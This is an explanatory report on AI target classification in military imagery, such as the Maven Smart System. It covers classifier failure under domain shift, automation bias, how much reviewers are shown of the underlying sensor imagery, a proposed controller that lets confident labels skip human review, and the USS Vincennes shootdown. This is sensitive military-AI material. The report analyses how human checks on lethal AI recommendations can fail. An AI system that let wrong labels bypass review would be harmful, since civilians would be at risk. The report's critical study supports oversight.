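# Showing operators the sensor imagery behind an AI target classification

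## AI target classification and the human check

AI target classification is the use of machine-learning software to label objects in military imagery, for example as "missile launcher" or "civilian truck". The imagery comes from drones, satellites and ground sensors, and includes photographs, video, thermal pictures and radar. Armed forces turned to this software because their sensors collect far more imagery than people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. People who watch screens for 16 hours a day also get tired and miss things, as Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a demonstration that DefenseScoop covered.

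The AI's label is usually a suggestion that a reviewer, who may be an analyst, an operator or an officer, accepts or rejects before anyone acts on it. One proposed safeguard is to give the reviewer a paired display, which shows the AI classification together with the sensor imagery behind it, as it was before the software added anything. The reviewer can then make a visual check by looking at the object and deciding whether the label fits. How useful this check is depends on how the software produces labels and how they go wrong.

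### From the drone to the strike

In an invented example, a drone films a flatbed truck carrying steel pipes along a country road. A detector, which is software that finds objects in images, processes the video frame by frame. For each object, it outputs a rectangle, called a bounding box, and a number for each class its developers defined. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known family of such detectors, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which since 2016 has used a single neural network to produce boxes and class probabilities fast enough for live video.

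Suppose the truck's numbers are 0.81 for "missile launcher", 0.16 for "civilian truck" and close to zero for the rest. The software picks the largest, so the label is "missile launcher" and the confidence score is 0.81. The score measures how strongly the pixels match the launcher pattern compared with the other patterns. It does not mean that 81 of every 100 such labels are right, and the real share can be far lower. A box appears on the screen only if the score clears a threshold set by the developers or operators.

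With the frame-by-frame method, the same truck can pass the threshold in one frame and fail in the next. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that this made boxes in early American software flicker on and off, which annoyed the analysts watching.

If the reviewer accepts the classification, the truck gets a location, an elevation and a description. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, uses AI to generate "points of interest", its term for everything before a decision to target, as Manson explained to NPR in *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). Staff may add other intelligence, consider where friendly forces and civilians are, and pick a weapon. A commander decides whether to strike, and drone or satellite imagery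 afterwards shows the result. The reviewer's acceptance matters because people later in the process may work from "launcher at these coordinates" and never go back to the video that shows the pipes.

According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program at a US Army base in North Carolina in 2020 scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

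### How a classifier learns, and where it fails

Developers train a modern classifier on pictures that people have labelled, rather than writing in a definition of a missile launcher. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The network can pick up any regularity that separates the classes in those pictures, such as a launch tube or, if most of the launchers stood on sand, the colour of the ground. Researchers call a regularity like ground colour a shortcut, and it works only as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures.

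Labelling is hard to do well. Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort in this field, first used volunteers from the armed services, who labelled imagery inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives across it. The agency that now oversees part of the work has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

Performance drops when conditions in the field differ from those in the training images, a problem known as domain shift. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists resolution, lighting, camera angle, road layout and vehicle type among the causes. Drones make the problem worse because they film small objects from changing heights against cluttered backgrounds. Infrared cameras help at night, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV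 domains* (2026) describes large shifts between infrared datasets too.

Camouflage can make a detector much less accurate. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures both whether the class is right and how well the box is placed around the vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 on ordinary vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, with branches and foliage lowering the score most. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were photographed close up from the ground and were still clearly visible. The difficulty was telling one type from another once leaves and netting had broken up the outline. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set raised the score to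 69.9, which recovers less than half of the loss.

Manson's account of Maven in the field also shows accuracy falling in new conditions, and by larger amounts. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not handle snow or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite pictures of Russian tanks and had the vendors retrain the software. These figures come from a reporter's interviews and lack details of the test methods, so they indicate only the rough size of the problem. Because retraining takes time, the software is least suited to its surroundings in the opening days of a war in a new place.

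This is why a high score on a prepared set of images offers little reassurance. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a study whose classifier reached 98.83 percent accuracy in sorting pictures of tanks, self-propelled artillery, transport aircraft and two kinds of helicopter. The researchers split one collection of 7,747 pictures into 6,197 for training and 1,550 for testing, so they did not test the classifier in a new setting. Even a simple decision tree, a weak method for classifying images, reached 90.12 percent, which suggests that the pictures were easy to tell apart. None of the five classes was civilian, so such a classifier would have to put the truck with the pipes into a military category unless its designers added a way to abstain.

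When targets are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a classifier is right 99 percent of the time on both launchers and trucks, and a region has 10 launchers and 9,990 trucks. It will correctly flag about 10 launchers, but it will also mistake about 100 trucks for launchers, so about ten of every eleven alerts will be wrong. In a test set split evenly between launchers and trucks, 99 percent of the same classifier's alerts would be right.

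To get closer to field conditions, Liezenga and colleagues ran eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, which none of the models' developers could have used in training. The detectors only had to identify objects as "person" or "vehicle". The best model reached an average precision of about 30 percent under a lenient rule for box placement. For small objects filmed from the air, under a stricter rule, no model exceeded 10 percent. Some of the shortfall is harmless, since a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel can count as an error but still give a soldier the information he needs. Because the models were trained on civilian pictures, the results show how little performance carries over without training on the right material, but they don't estimate how well fielded military systems perform.

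There are few public accuracy figures for fielded systems, and they are getting old. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises tests, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since then but gives no accuracy figure.

### False alarms and misses

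A false alarm is an object that the system wrongly labels a target, such as the truck with the pipes. If nobody catches the error, the strike kills the driver and anyone nearby, wastes a weapon, and may give away the attacker's position. A miss is a real target that the system does not label as one. A launcher that nobody flags survives to fire, perhaps at a city or at the attacker's own troops.

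An attack in Syria in 2019 shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a false alarm. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in a strike. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the label "vehicle" could not show whether it was a valid target, and if Barakat is telling the truth, it was not.

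The same technology can also spot a bystander faster than people can. Manson told NPR that American forces were about to target a farmer who was crossing a field. They called off the strike in time, but the people watching took about 40 seconds to notice him, while the software picked him out very quickly. Human analysts working without AI also make grave mistakes, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the bombing of a school in Minab to them.

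When developers raise the threshold, they remove some false alarms but create more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Where they set it should depend on the circumstances. Manson told Hendrix that people in the programme saw a wrong shot at sea, where the weapon hits water, as quite different from one in a city. Manson also said the US military would probably accept more risk in a major war. A visual check helps mainly with false alarms, because when the system misses a target, no box appears on the screen for the reviewer to question.

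### Decision support systems and Maven

Software that labels the truck and leaves the rest to people is a decision support system. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, use the term for cases where a person relies on an AI system in making a decision. They exclude the physical control of weapons, such as steering a missile in its final approach. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, makes the same distinction. Under it, a system that identifies a target and lets an operator decide whether to engage is not autonomous, even if some of its functions are. With decision support, a wrong label harms nobody until a person acts on it, and the legal duty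 to verify targets gives that person a reason to check it first.

The best-known platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, a data company, builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. The platform combines video, satellite pictures, radar and other intelligence on one map-based screen, and at Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Yellow boxes mark the objects that its computer-vision models detect. Analysts validate the labels, and a user can then compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that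 its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The article also quotes Stanley crediting it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

Decision-support systems can become more autonomous in practice. Manson found that the developers of the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. By 2023 and 2024, computers were taking over three of these, and the person was becoming a supervisor at another. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

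### What the reviewer has to go on

People can trust such a system too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong answer, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Probasco and colleagues warn that untrained users may assume the computer is right even when their own judgement differs. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct answer, often after seeing it fail.

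Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion is easy to recognise from behaviour alone. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, relates that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. Its detections were wrong more than half the time even after it had begun to prove helpful, so disconnecting it looks more like good sense than aversion. Continuing to ignore the software's boxes would have been aversion during a later raid, when one marked a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed. Kraus also quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may be automation bias, or a competent person agreeing with a series of correct labels.

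A human check can catch a wrong label only if the reviewer has some means of telling it from a right one. Suppose an AI labels a hundred vehicles "missile launcher", all with the same confidence score, and 60 are launchers and 40 are trucks. A reviewer who sees only the labels can accept them all, and pass 40 trucks on towards a strike, or reject them all, and lose 60 launchers. The reviewer could only guess which to accept, unless intelligence from another source distinguished them. A reviewer who also has the sensor imagery can check whether a vehicle is carrying a launch tube or a load of pipes. The imagery provides evidence about that particular vehicle, which a label and a general accuracy figure cannot. But if the truck is only twenty pixels long in the image, the pipes may not be visible.

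## Designs that put the sensor imagery in front of the reviewer

Paired displays differ in how much of the original imagery they give the reviewer. The label can appear on live video or beside a small image cropped around the object. Designers can also show the crop within a wider view, add an older image of the same place, or link the label to the original file. Armed forces and their suppliers already have most of these features, but they generally promote them as ways to work faster or save bandwidth and say less about catching wrong labels.

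### Live video and cropped pictures

According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System puts its yellow boxes directly on live drone and satellite feeds. Commercial video players work similarly. ImpleoTV's player draws detections on both the video and a map, according to the company's *VMTI (MISB 0903.X)*. If the data contain only the target's centre, the map shows a cross, which looks the same for a launcher and a truck.

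Live video lets the reviewer see the pipes on the truck from several angles as the drone circles, and perhaps see the truck pull in at a building site. A reviewer who controls the camera can also look for a better angle. Puscas cites studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera", meaning they cared about pointing it at the right place and preferred not to steer the aircraft.

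The drawback is the amount of data. High-definition video with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 30 frames a second and 24 bits a pixel takes about 1,500 megabits a second. If the radio link carries 5 megabits a second, software on the drone has to shrink the video about 300-fold. JITC's *GEOINT TRF* (2023), a form the US military uses to test imagery systems, lists the compression methods AVC and HEVC, which are also common in online video. They save space by storing mainly the changes between frames and by smoothing out fine texture, which can make a load of pipes twenty pixels long look like one smooth tube.

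Compression can also leave the reviewer with a worse picture than the classifier had. In the Pentagon's Smart Sensor project, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab presented in 2022, the AI runs on a computer aboard the drone and can use video straight from the camera. A reviewer on the ground may get only a compressed copy, which may lack some of the detail needed to check the classification.

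When the link cannot carry video, the drone can send a crop instead. The US standard for reporting moving targets in video, ST 0903, allows for such crops, which it calls "chips". According to the passage reproduced in WestRidge Systems' software documentation, chips are for places where bandwidth is short and the operator cannot see the underlying video. A crop 200 pixels square is 120 kilobytes, or 12 after tenfold compression, so the same 5-megabit link could carry about 50 a second. About 45 would fit on a high-definition screen at full size, which lets a reviewer compare many vehicles at once.

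Crops also suit small screens. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports trials in which a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link. Company representatives indicated that the software could handle the rest of the chain to the weapon once a person had approved the target. A phone that also has to serve for the visual check has room for only one picture and a few lines of text.

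Cropping an image around a target removes its surroundings. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a crop 200 pixels wide covers 60 metres of ground, so a crop centred on a truck would leave out a building site 100 metres up the road. A nine-metre truck is 30 pixels long at that resolution, and enlarging the crop adds no detail.

With video, the software also chooses which frame to send. If it sends the one with the highest score, the reviewer sees the truck when it looked most like a launcher. Sending three or four frames from different angles, including one with a low score, would give a fairer view and use only slightly more bandwidth.

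### Wider views, older images and links to the source

Showing the crop inside a wider view lets the reviewer see the target's surroundings. Maxar sells a maritime product that works in roughly this way. Its software finds vessels across thousands of square kilometres of sea, and the user zooms in on one ship to see its cargo and activity. The method suits ships because a 200-metre vessel is more than 600 pixels long in 30-centimetre imagery.

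For the truck, a view 600 metres across has 100 times as many pixels as the 60-metre crop. Software can shrink the wide view to 400 pixels square, which is only four times as much data as the crop. Roads and buildings remain visible at that size, but people can't be seen and cars are only specks. The reviewer also needs space for both pictures and a mark on the wide view showing where the crop belongs.

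Showing a radar image beside the AI's label helps only a reviewer who has learned to read radar images. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle often appears as a cluster of bright reflections with no familiar outline. In 2025 the companies SATIM and ICEYE launched a service that delivers satellite radar images together with automatic detections of vessels, aircraft and vehicles (Schreiber, 2025, *AI powered SAR imagery analysis tool launched by SATIM and ICEYE*). The announced accuracy is above 90 percent.

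An earlier image of the same place can show whether an object is new. If a dozen similar trucks have stood in the same yard for months beside stacks of pipe, the label "missile launcher" is less likely to be right. Maxar (2025) announced a contract with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery for the US government. The contract could support such comparisons, since Maxar's software identifies aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites and helps the agency count them and find trends and anomalies. If a count jumps from 4 to 16, an analyst knows where to look but still needs both images to see whether the new vehicles are launchers or delivery trucks.

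Before-and-after images can also mislead, because snow, shadows or a different camera angle can make an unchanged object look new. Showing both images takes twice the screen space, but the older one can be stored near the reviewer so that only the new one has to be sent over a slow link. An old picture of an open road adds little when the reviewer is looking at a vehicle that the drone first saw there five minutes ago.

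A link to the original file allows the most thorough check. ST 0903 lets a label include the address of a stored image instead of the image itself. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* also lists the standard's fields for the algorithm, the confidence score and the start and end times of a track. The video can carry more metadata, or data about the picture. The JITC form has entries for a required minimum set of metadata, precise position, image quality and a core identifier, which ties the video to its sensor. Metadata allows people to find a video in a database and synchronise it with other data, according to an older guide, *Standards for Motion*.

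If the screen shows the sensor, place and date, the reviewer can notice that an image is three weeks old or comes from the next valley before judging what is in it. A link to the image uses almost no bandwidth until someone opens it, but opening it requires a working connection and perhaps a security clearance. The Maven Smart System combines data of different security classification levels (Breaking Defense, 2025), so a user may see a label without having permission to open its source.

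Links to the source imagery are especially useful after fusion, when software merges several sources into one result. Breaking Defense distinguishes NGA Maven, a tool for analysing imagery, from the Maven Smart System, which also takes in material such as readiness reports and social media posts. Smart System users choose which datasets to see, so the imagery may not be on the screen. CSIS adds that the platform can import detections from other companies' AI, so the original picture may be in another system.

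Fusion software can combine a radar track, a drone detection and an intercepted radio signal into a single symbol on a map. The reviewer cannot tell from the symbol alone whether the three sensors detected the same vehicle or the software combined signals from three different vehicles. Listing every source with its own image, time and position would expose such a mistake, but would require several windows instead of one symbol.

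### Choosing which labels people check

These displays help only if someone looks at the imagery. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College proposed a system for deciding when someone has to. They had in mind a war between large armies, in which satellites could scan a wide area and AI could pick out thousands of possible targets in seconds. If analysts had to re-inspect every one, some targets would move or attack while waiting for review.

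The design divides the work into stages. AI detects a target in the sensor feeds, matches it with a weapon, and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly troops. An officer then validates the target and authorises fire, a stage reserved for people. For each target, a small program called a controller sets how much a person must verify in the earlier stages.

The controller uses two inputs, the AI's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with something like a dial. A commander might turn the dial down in a city full of civilians, and up in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. If confidence and tolerance are both low, human involvement is at its maximum, and a person must verify the output of every stage. If both are high, involvement is at its minimum, and the AI completes everything before the final authorisation. With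 moderate involvement, a person steps in if either the AI's confidence or its risk estimate fails a strict threshold.

The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories, so a small change in the score does not suddenly change how the system treats a target. In one example from the paper, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and an AI confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. That makes four combinations, each with its own rule and a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule's output is 0 for minimum involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. If the four outputs are 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, their weighted average is 0.5, which means moderate involvement. An average below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

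The truck with the pipes had a confidence score of 0.81. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that 80 percent confidence might count as 85 percent high and 15 percent moderate. If the commander's tolerance is fully high, the rule for high confidence outputs 0. Even if the rule for moderate confidence outputs 0.5, the weighted average is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The truck therefore gets minimum involvement, and nobody has to look at it before the final stage. At that stage, an officer reviews "the targeting information and recommendations from AI", but Lowrance and colleagues do not specify that this must include the image.

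The design fails when the AI gives a high score to the wrong class. Lowrance and colleagues treat the classifier's score as the probability that a given type of target is in the image. But the scores must add up to one across the classes the network was trained on, so even a vehicle that belongs to none of them can get a score near one for some class.

The paper acknowledges that unfamiliar conditions make a classifier less accurate. The controller is designed to send more labels for human review when the classifier's confidence falls. But if confidence stays high despite the lower accuracy, wrong labels will bypass review when people most need to inspect them. The paper proposes retraining the classifier, which would come too late for those labels.

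Missed targets never enter the queue, so Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to spot-check imagery without any cue from the AI. Inspecting a random sample of the labels that skipped the queue would also help catch confident false alarms. They also suggest that a later controller could learn from whether people had to correct its past decisions. That could make the problem worse, because errors that nobody inspected would count as successes. They left experiments to future work, so they did not measure the time saved or the errors let through.

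The Smart Sensor project addresses misplaced confidence more directly with a "competency measure", which starts from the usual confidence score but also accounts for how the machine was trained for the task. If a detector was trained without images of snow, the measure should be low for a snowy scene even when the confidence score is high. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab developed the interface with drone crews, intelligence analysts and targeting staff, and included features to make users more likely to notice machine errors and step in. The lab published no figures on how many errors users noticed.

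### What reviewers need from an interface

According to Puscas, an interface should let people observe an autonomous system's state, predict how it will behave and direct it. Her study concerns autonomous weapons, but the same needs arise when a person reviews labels. Observing the system includes knowing whether a feed is live and what the AI has marked. Predicting its behaviour requires knowing, for instance, that the AI does badly in snow. To direct the system, the reviewer needs a way to reject or correct a label and to ask for another picture.

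A paired display helps most with observing. A reviewer can't tell from one picture of a truck that the AI has classified every flatbed in the district as a launcher since morning. To predict errors like that, the reviewer needs training and some record of the AI's recent mistakes.

Puscas also warns against taking a "clear" interface to mean a simple one. Many experts in cognitive systems engineering, who study how people work with complex machines, believe that a tidy screen hides complexity without removing it. For example, a single map symbol marked "missile launcher" is easy to read, but it can hide the fact that the label rests on an old photograph or a doubtful match between two sensors. Puscas still recommends that the screen concentrate on information that matters to the mission, and that users understand before they start what the system can do and how it may change as it learns.

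People who only supervise a machine lose concentration. Puscas cites a suggestion from the British defence ministry that interfaces keep operators mentally engaged by asking them to search for defined objects. A paired display could ask the reviewer to mark the launch tube before accepting the label "missile launcher". In the truck example, a reviewer looking for the tube might find pipes instead. Marking the tube would take longer than pressing "accept", and Puscas doubts that screen design alone can keep people alert.

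*Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a framework written for NATO by Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues, goes further in connecting labels with their sources. It proposes visual analytics, which combines interactive graphics with analysis software, as the main channel between people and AI. An analyst could start from a summary, drill down into the details, trace where the data came from and see how uncertain the result is. For the truck, that would mean moving from the map symbol to the video frame and then to the original file. The analyst could also send a correction back to the AI.

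Lavigne and colleagues see a similar need in cyber defence, where AI alerts often name the suspicious signal but omit its context. They want explanations designed into a system from the start, and they object to using them to compensate for an unreliable model. They also argue that neither users nor developers can ensure on their own that an AI keeps working, so a central team should monitor it for changes in its data and performance. Such a team could spot a winter rise in rejected labels across many reviewers, which no single reviewer would see. The framework comes from a position paper with no experiments and no targeting display, so its value for the visual check is untested.

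### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft by radar and did not use a modern AI classifier, but the case is relevant because the crew had no picture of the plane and judged it from symbols, numbers and one another's reports.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the events from the data tapes of the USS Vincennes. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator selected the plane on a screen and checked its IFF signal, an automatic radio reply that helps to tell friend from foe. The zone in which the equipment picked up replies stayed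 near the airport instead of following the plane, so the code the operator saw could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew attached the code to the airliner's symbol and labelled the plane an F-14 fighter. This was a fusion error, because the signal probably came from a different aircraft.

The captain and his senior officers relied on four large screens, which showed aircraft as symbols with short text labels. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so it appeared on smaller read-outs at individual consoles. As the plane came closer, one crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the read-out at that station would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed the report to the captain without checking the read-out on his own console. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after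 he learned of a possible threat. When the missiles struck, the plane was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

Later accounts draw opposite lessons from this. Puscas blames excessive trust in Aegis and a complex and inadequate display, which made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship when it was moving away. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output.

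The official inquiry contradicts both accounts on important points. The plane was climbing but still getting closer to the ship, and Aegis did not identify it as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Aegis had the correct altitude and an IFF code that both civilian and military planes can send. The crew overlooked or misread correct data rather than rejecting a correct classification.

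Too much trust in Aegis does not explain the error well either. U.S. Department of Defense investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information. His officers trusted their colleagues' reports more than the numbers on their consoles, although the crew did trust the misleading IFF reading too much. The military was investigating itself and recommended no punishment, but the altitude findings are easier to believe because they come from recorded data and reflect badly on the crew.

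Puscas is right that the display contributed. The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF zone follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the screens to separate vital information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the decision.

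The investigators considered visual identification the only sure way to tell a civilian aircraft from a hostile one, but no fighter patrol was available to go and look. A clear picture would have been strong evidence, since an Airbus A300 is nearly three times as long as an F-14. But the air-defence officer did not check an altitude reading on the console in front of him, and under the same pressure he might have overlooked a picture too.

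## Boxes, heat maps and confidence scores on the image

Software usually adds marks to the sensor imagery, such as a box around a truck, the text "missile launcher 0.81" beside it, an arrow at the edge of the screen, or a tint over part of the picture. In experiments, these marks usually help reviewers find objects faster. They also affect how readily reviewers believe a label. They do much less to help people notice that a label is wrong, and some make errors harder to notice.

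### Boxes and arrows

People searching a cluttered scene inspect objects more or less one at a time, and a box or an arrow lets them skip most of the objects. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the time saved. If a scene holds n similar objects and a person needs T seconds to reject each one, the person finds the target halfway through on average. The search then takes a + nT/2 seconds, where a is the time to confirm the target and respond. An arrow to the right object shortens this to a + T. With 48 objects and 0.4 seconds for each, the arrow should save a little over nine seconds.

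In the experiment, 56 students from an introductory psychology course wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view. They sat in a room with 48 small models made of coloured toy blocks. Before each trial, a student studied a picture of one model for five seconds and then had to find that model. Each student did 12 trials with an arrow pointing at the target, 12 with a small map that highlighted it, 12 with a picture of it that stayed in view, and 12 with no help.

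The cue was always right for half of the students and wrong in 17 percent of trials for the other half, whose instructions warned them that this could happen. In those trials, a look-alike replaced the target, and the arrow and the map led to it. The correct response was to select a blue block that meant "not present".

Without help, students were right 65 percent of the time. The arrow made them about ten seconds faster, and they were right in 89 percent of trials when it pointed to the real target. When it pointed to the look-alike, only 13 percent noticed. Students who caught the error took about 41 seconds, while those who followed the wrong arrow took about 11. The picture made students slower than they were without help, and their accuracy was 80 percent when the target was there and 43 percent when a look-alike had replaced it. (One sentence in the paper gives 57 percent instead of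 43, but that conflicts with the error rate the paper reports.) The arrow was therefore the most effective cue, but also the one students most often followed without looking carefully at the objects.

The students using the picture could compare it directly with the model in front of them, while those using the arrow had to rely on memory. A paired display could allow the same kind of comparison by showing a reference photograph of a real launcher next to the truck, though comparing them would take time. The experiment was limited because none of the students searched for targets professionally and each saw only two wrong cues of each type. But Warden and colleagues also cite an earlier test with soldiers, in which a cue in a headset helped more than one on a hand-held screen when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong. The soldiers with the headset cue also noticed fewer dangerous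 targets that it had not marked.

Radiologists know this last problem well, because software has circled suspicious spots on their images for decades. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews the older experiments. In one, circles on chest X-rays helped trainee doctors judge tumours inside the circles but made them worse at detecting tumours outside. In another, marks improved radiologists' performance when the software found 90 percent of the targets and added only one false mark for every two images. Less accurate software lowered their performance, mainly because they missed more of the targets it had left unmarked. In a third, participants missed twice as many targets with a mark in the wrong place as with no mark. Similarly, a box on the truck with the pipes could draw the reviewer's attention away from a real launcher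 under the trees nearby.

Marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. When a box was correct, their eyes reached the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner. They also spent almost five seconds longer on the whole image and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. All three did the session with boxes first, though, so practice may explain part of the difference in time. Matsumoto and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which AI support improved accuracy but readers looked at less of the breast.

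False boxes affected the three radiologists differently. On 12 X-rays with no abnormality and one false box, one reader's accuracy fell from 58 percent without the box to 17 percent with it. The other two fell from 100 percent to 92 and 83 percent. Experience may explain some of the difference. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks on brain scans cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63 to 23 percent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) likewise reports weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where professionals did tasks from their own jobs. An analyst with years of practice identifying vehicles may therefore be less likely than a new recruit to accept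 a false box.

### Soft highlighting and displayed confidence

A box looks the same whether the classifier's score is 0.51 or 0.99. Soft highlighting replaces the box with a tint that grows stronger as the score rises. Kneusel and Mozer tested the idea by having people search black-and-white satellite images for a branch of a fast-food chain.

To produce the tint, their software used a neural network to estimate the probability that each patch of 100 by 100 pixels contained a restaurant. It assigned that probability to the patch's central pixel, smoothed the values across neighbouring pixels, and then coloured the image red in proportion to them. It left each pixel's brightness unchanged, so the tint did not hide any detail. For comparison, the researchers also made versions with boxes around every peak above 0.5. These images had six boxes on average and at most one restaurant each, so on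 average at least five boxes were false alarms.

In an experiment with 90 online participants, a buzzer sounded after each wrong click. People found 71 percent of the restaurants when the images had the tint, 63 percent when they had boxes and 44 percent when they had no marks. Another 90 people did the task without the buzzer and found 34, 29 and 18 percent. The tint also helped people find restaurants that scored below 0.5, which would have received no box. But without the buzzer, both kinds of mark made people more likely to click on a supposed restaurant in an image that contained none. The participants were beginners, and Kneusel and Mozer left open how much experts would gain.

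Marking figures with a soft glow gave no clear benefit to soldiers watching a moving scene. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a US Army experiment, placed 40 soldiers in a virtual street where a figure in camouflage walked towards them. They had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot the figure or let it pass, and also report any civilian who appeared in a window. The figure had a yellow box, a soft yellow glow or no mark. When boxes or glows were used, a third of the civilians in the street were falsely marked.

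Error rates were about the same in all three conditions. Soldiers found the glow more frustrating than no mark, and some complained of eye discomfort, perhaps because the coarse rendering made the glow seem to flicker. The experiment was a limited test of soft highlighting because the glow did not vary with the classifier's confidence, and because the figure appeared in one of only four places, so the soldiers hardly needed help to find it.

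A follow-up study, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), kept the box and added a gauge above it. The gauge was a bar or a row of ten dots showing how likely the figure was to be an enemy, and it changed ten times a second. At 75 percent, three quarters of the bar or eight of the dots were full. The figure started 50 or 75 metres away. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the analysis covers 29 of them.

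The gauge did not clearly reduce errors overall, but it changed how soldiers judged distant figures in the clearest uniforms. With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy", and that answer was wrong about 18 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for "friendly". "Enemy" was wrong 39 percent of the time with the bar and 33 percent with the dots, so soldiers had lost most or all of that caution. For figures that started nearby, they stayed cautious in every condition.

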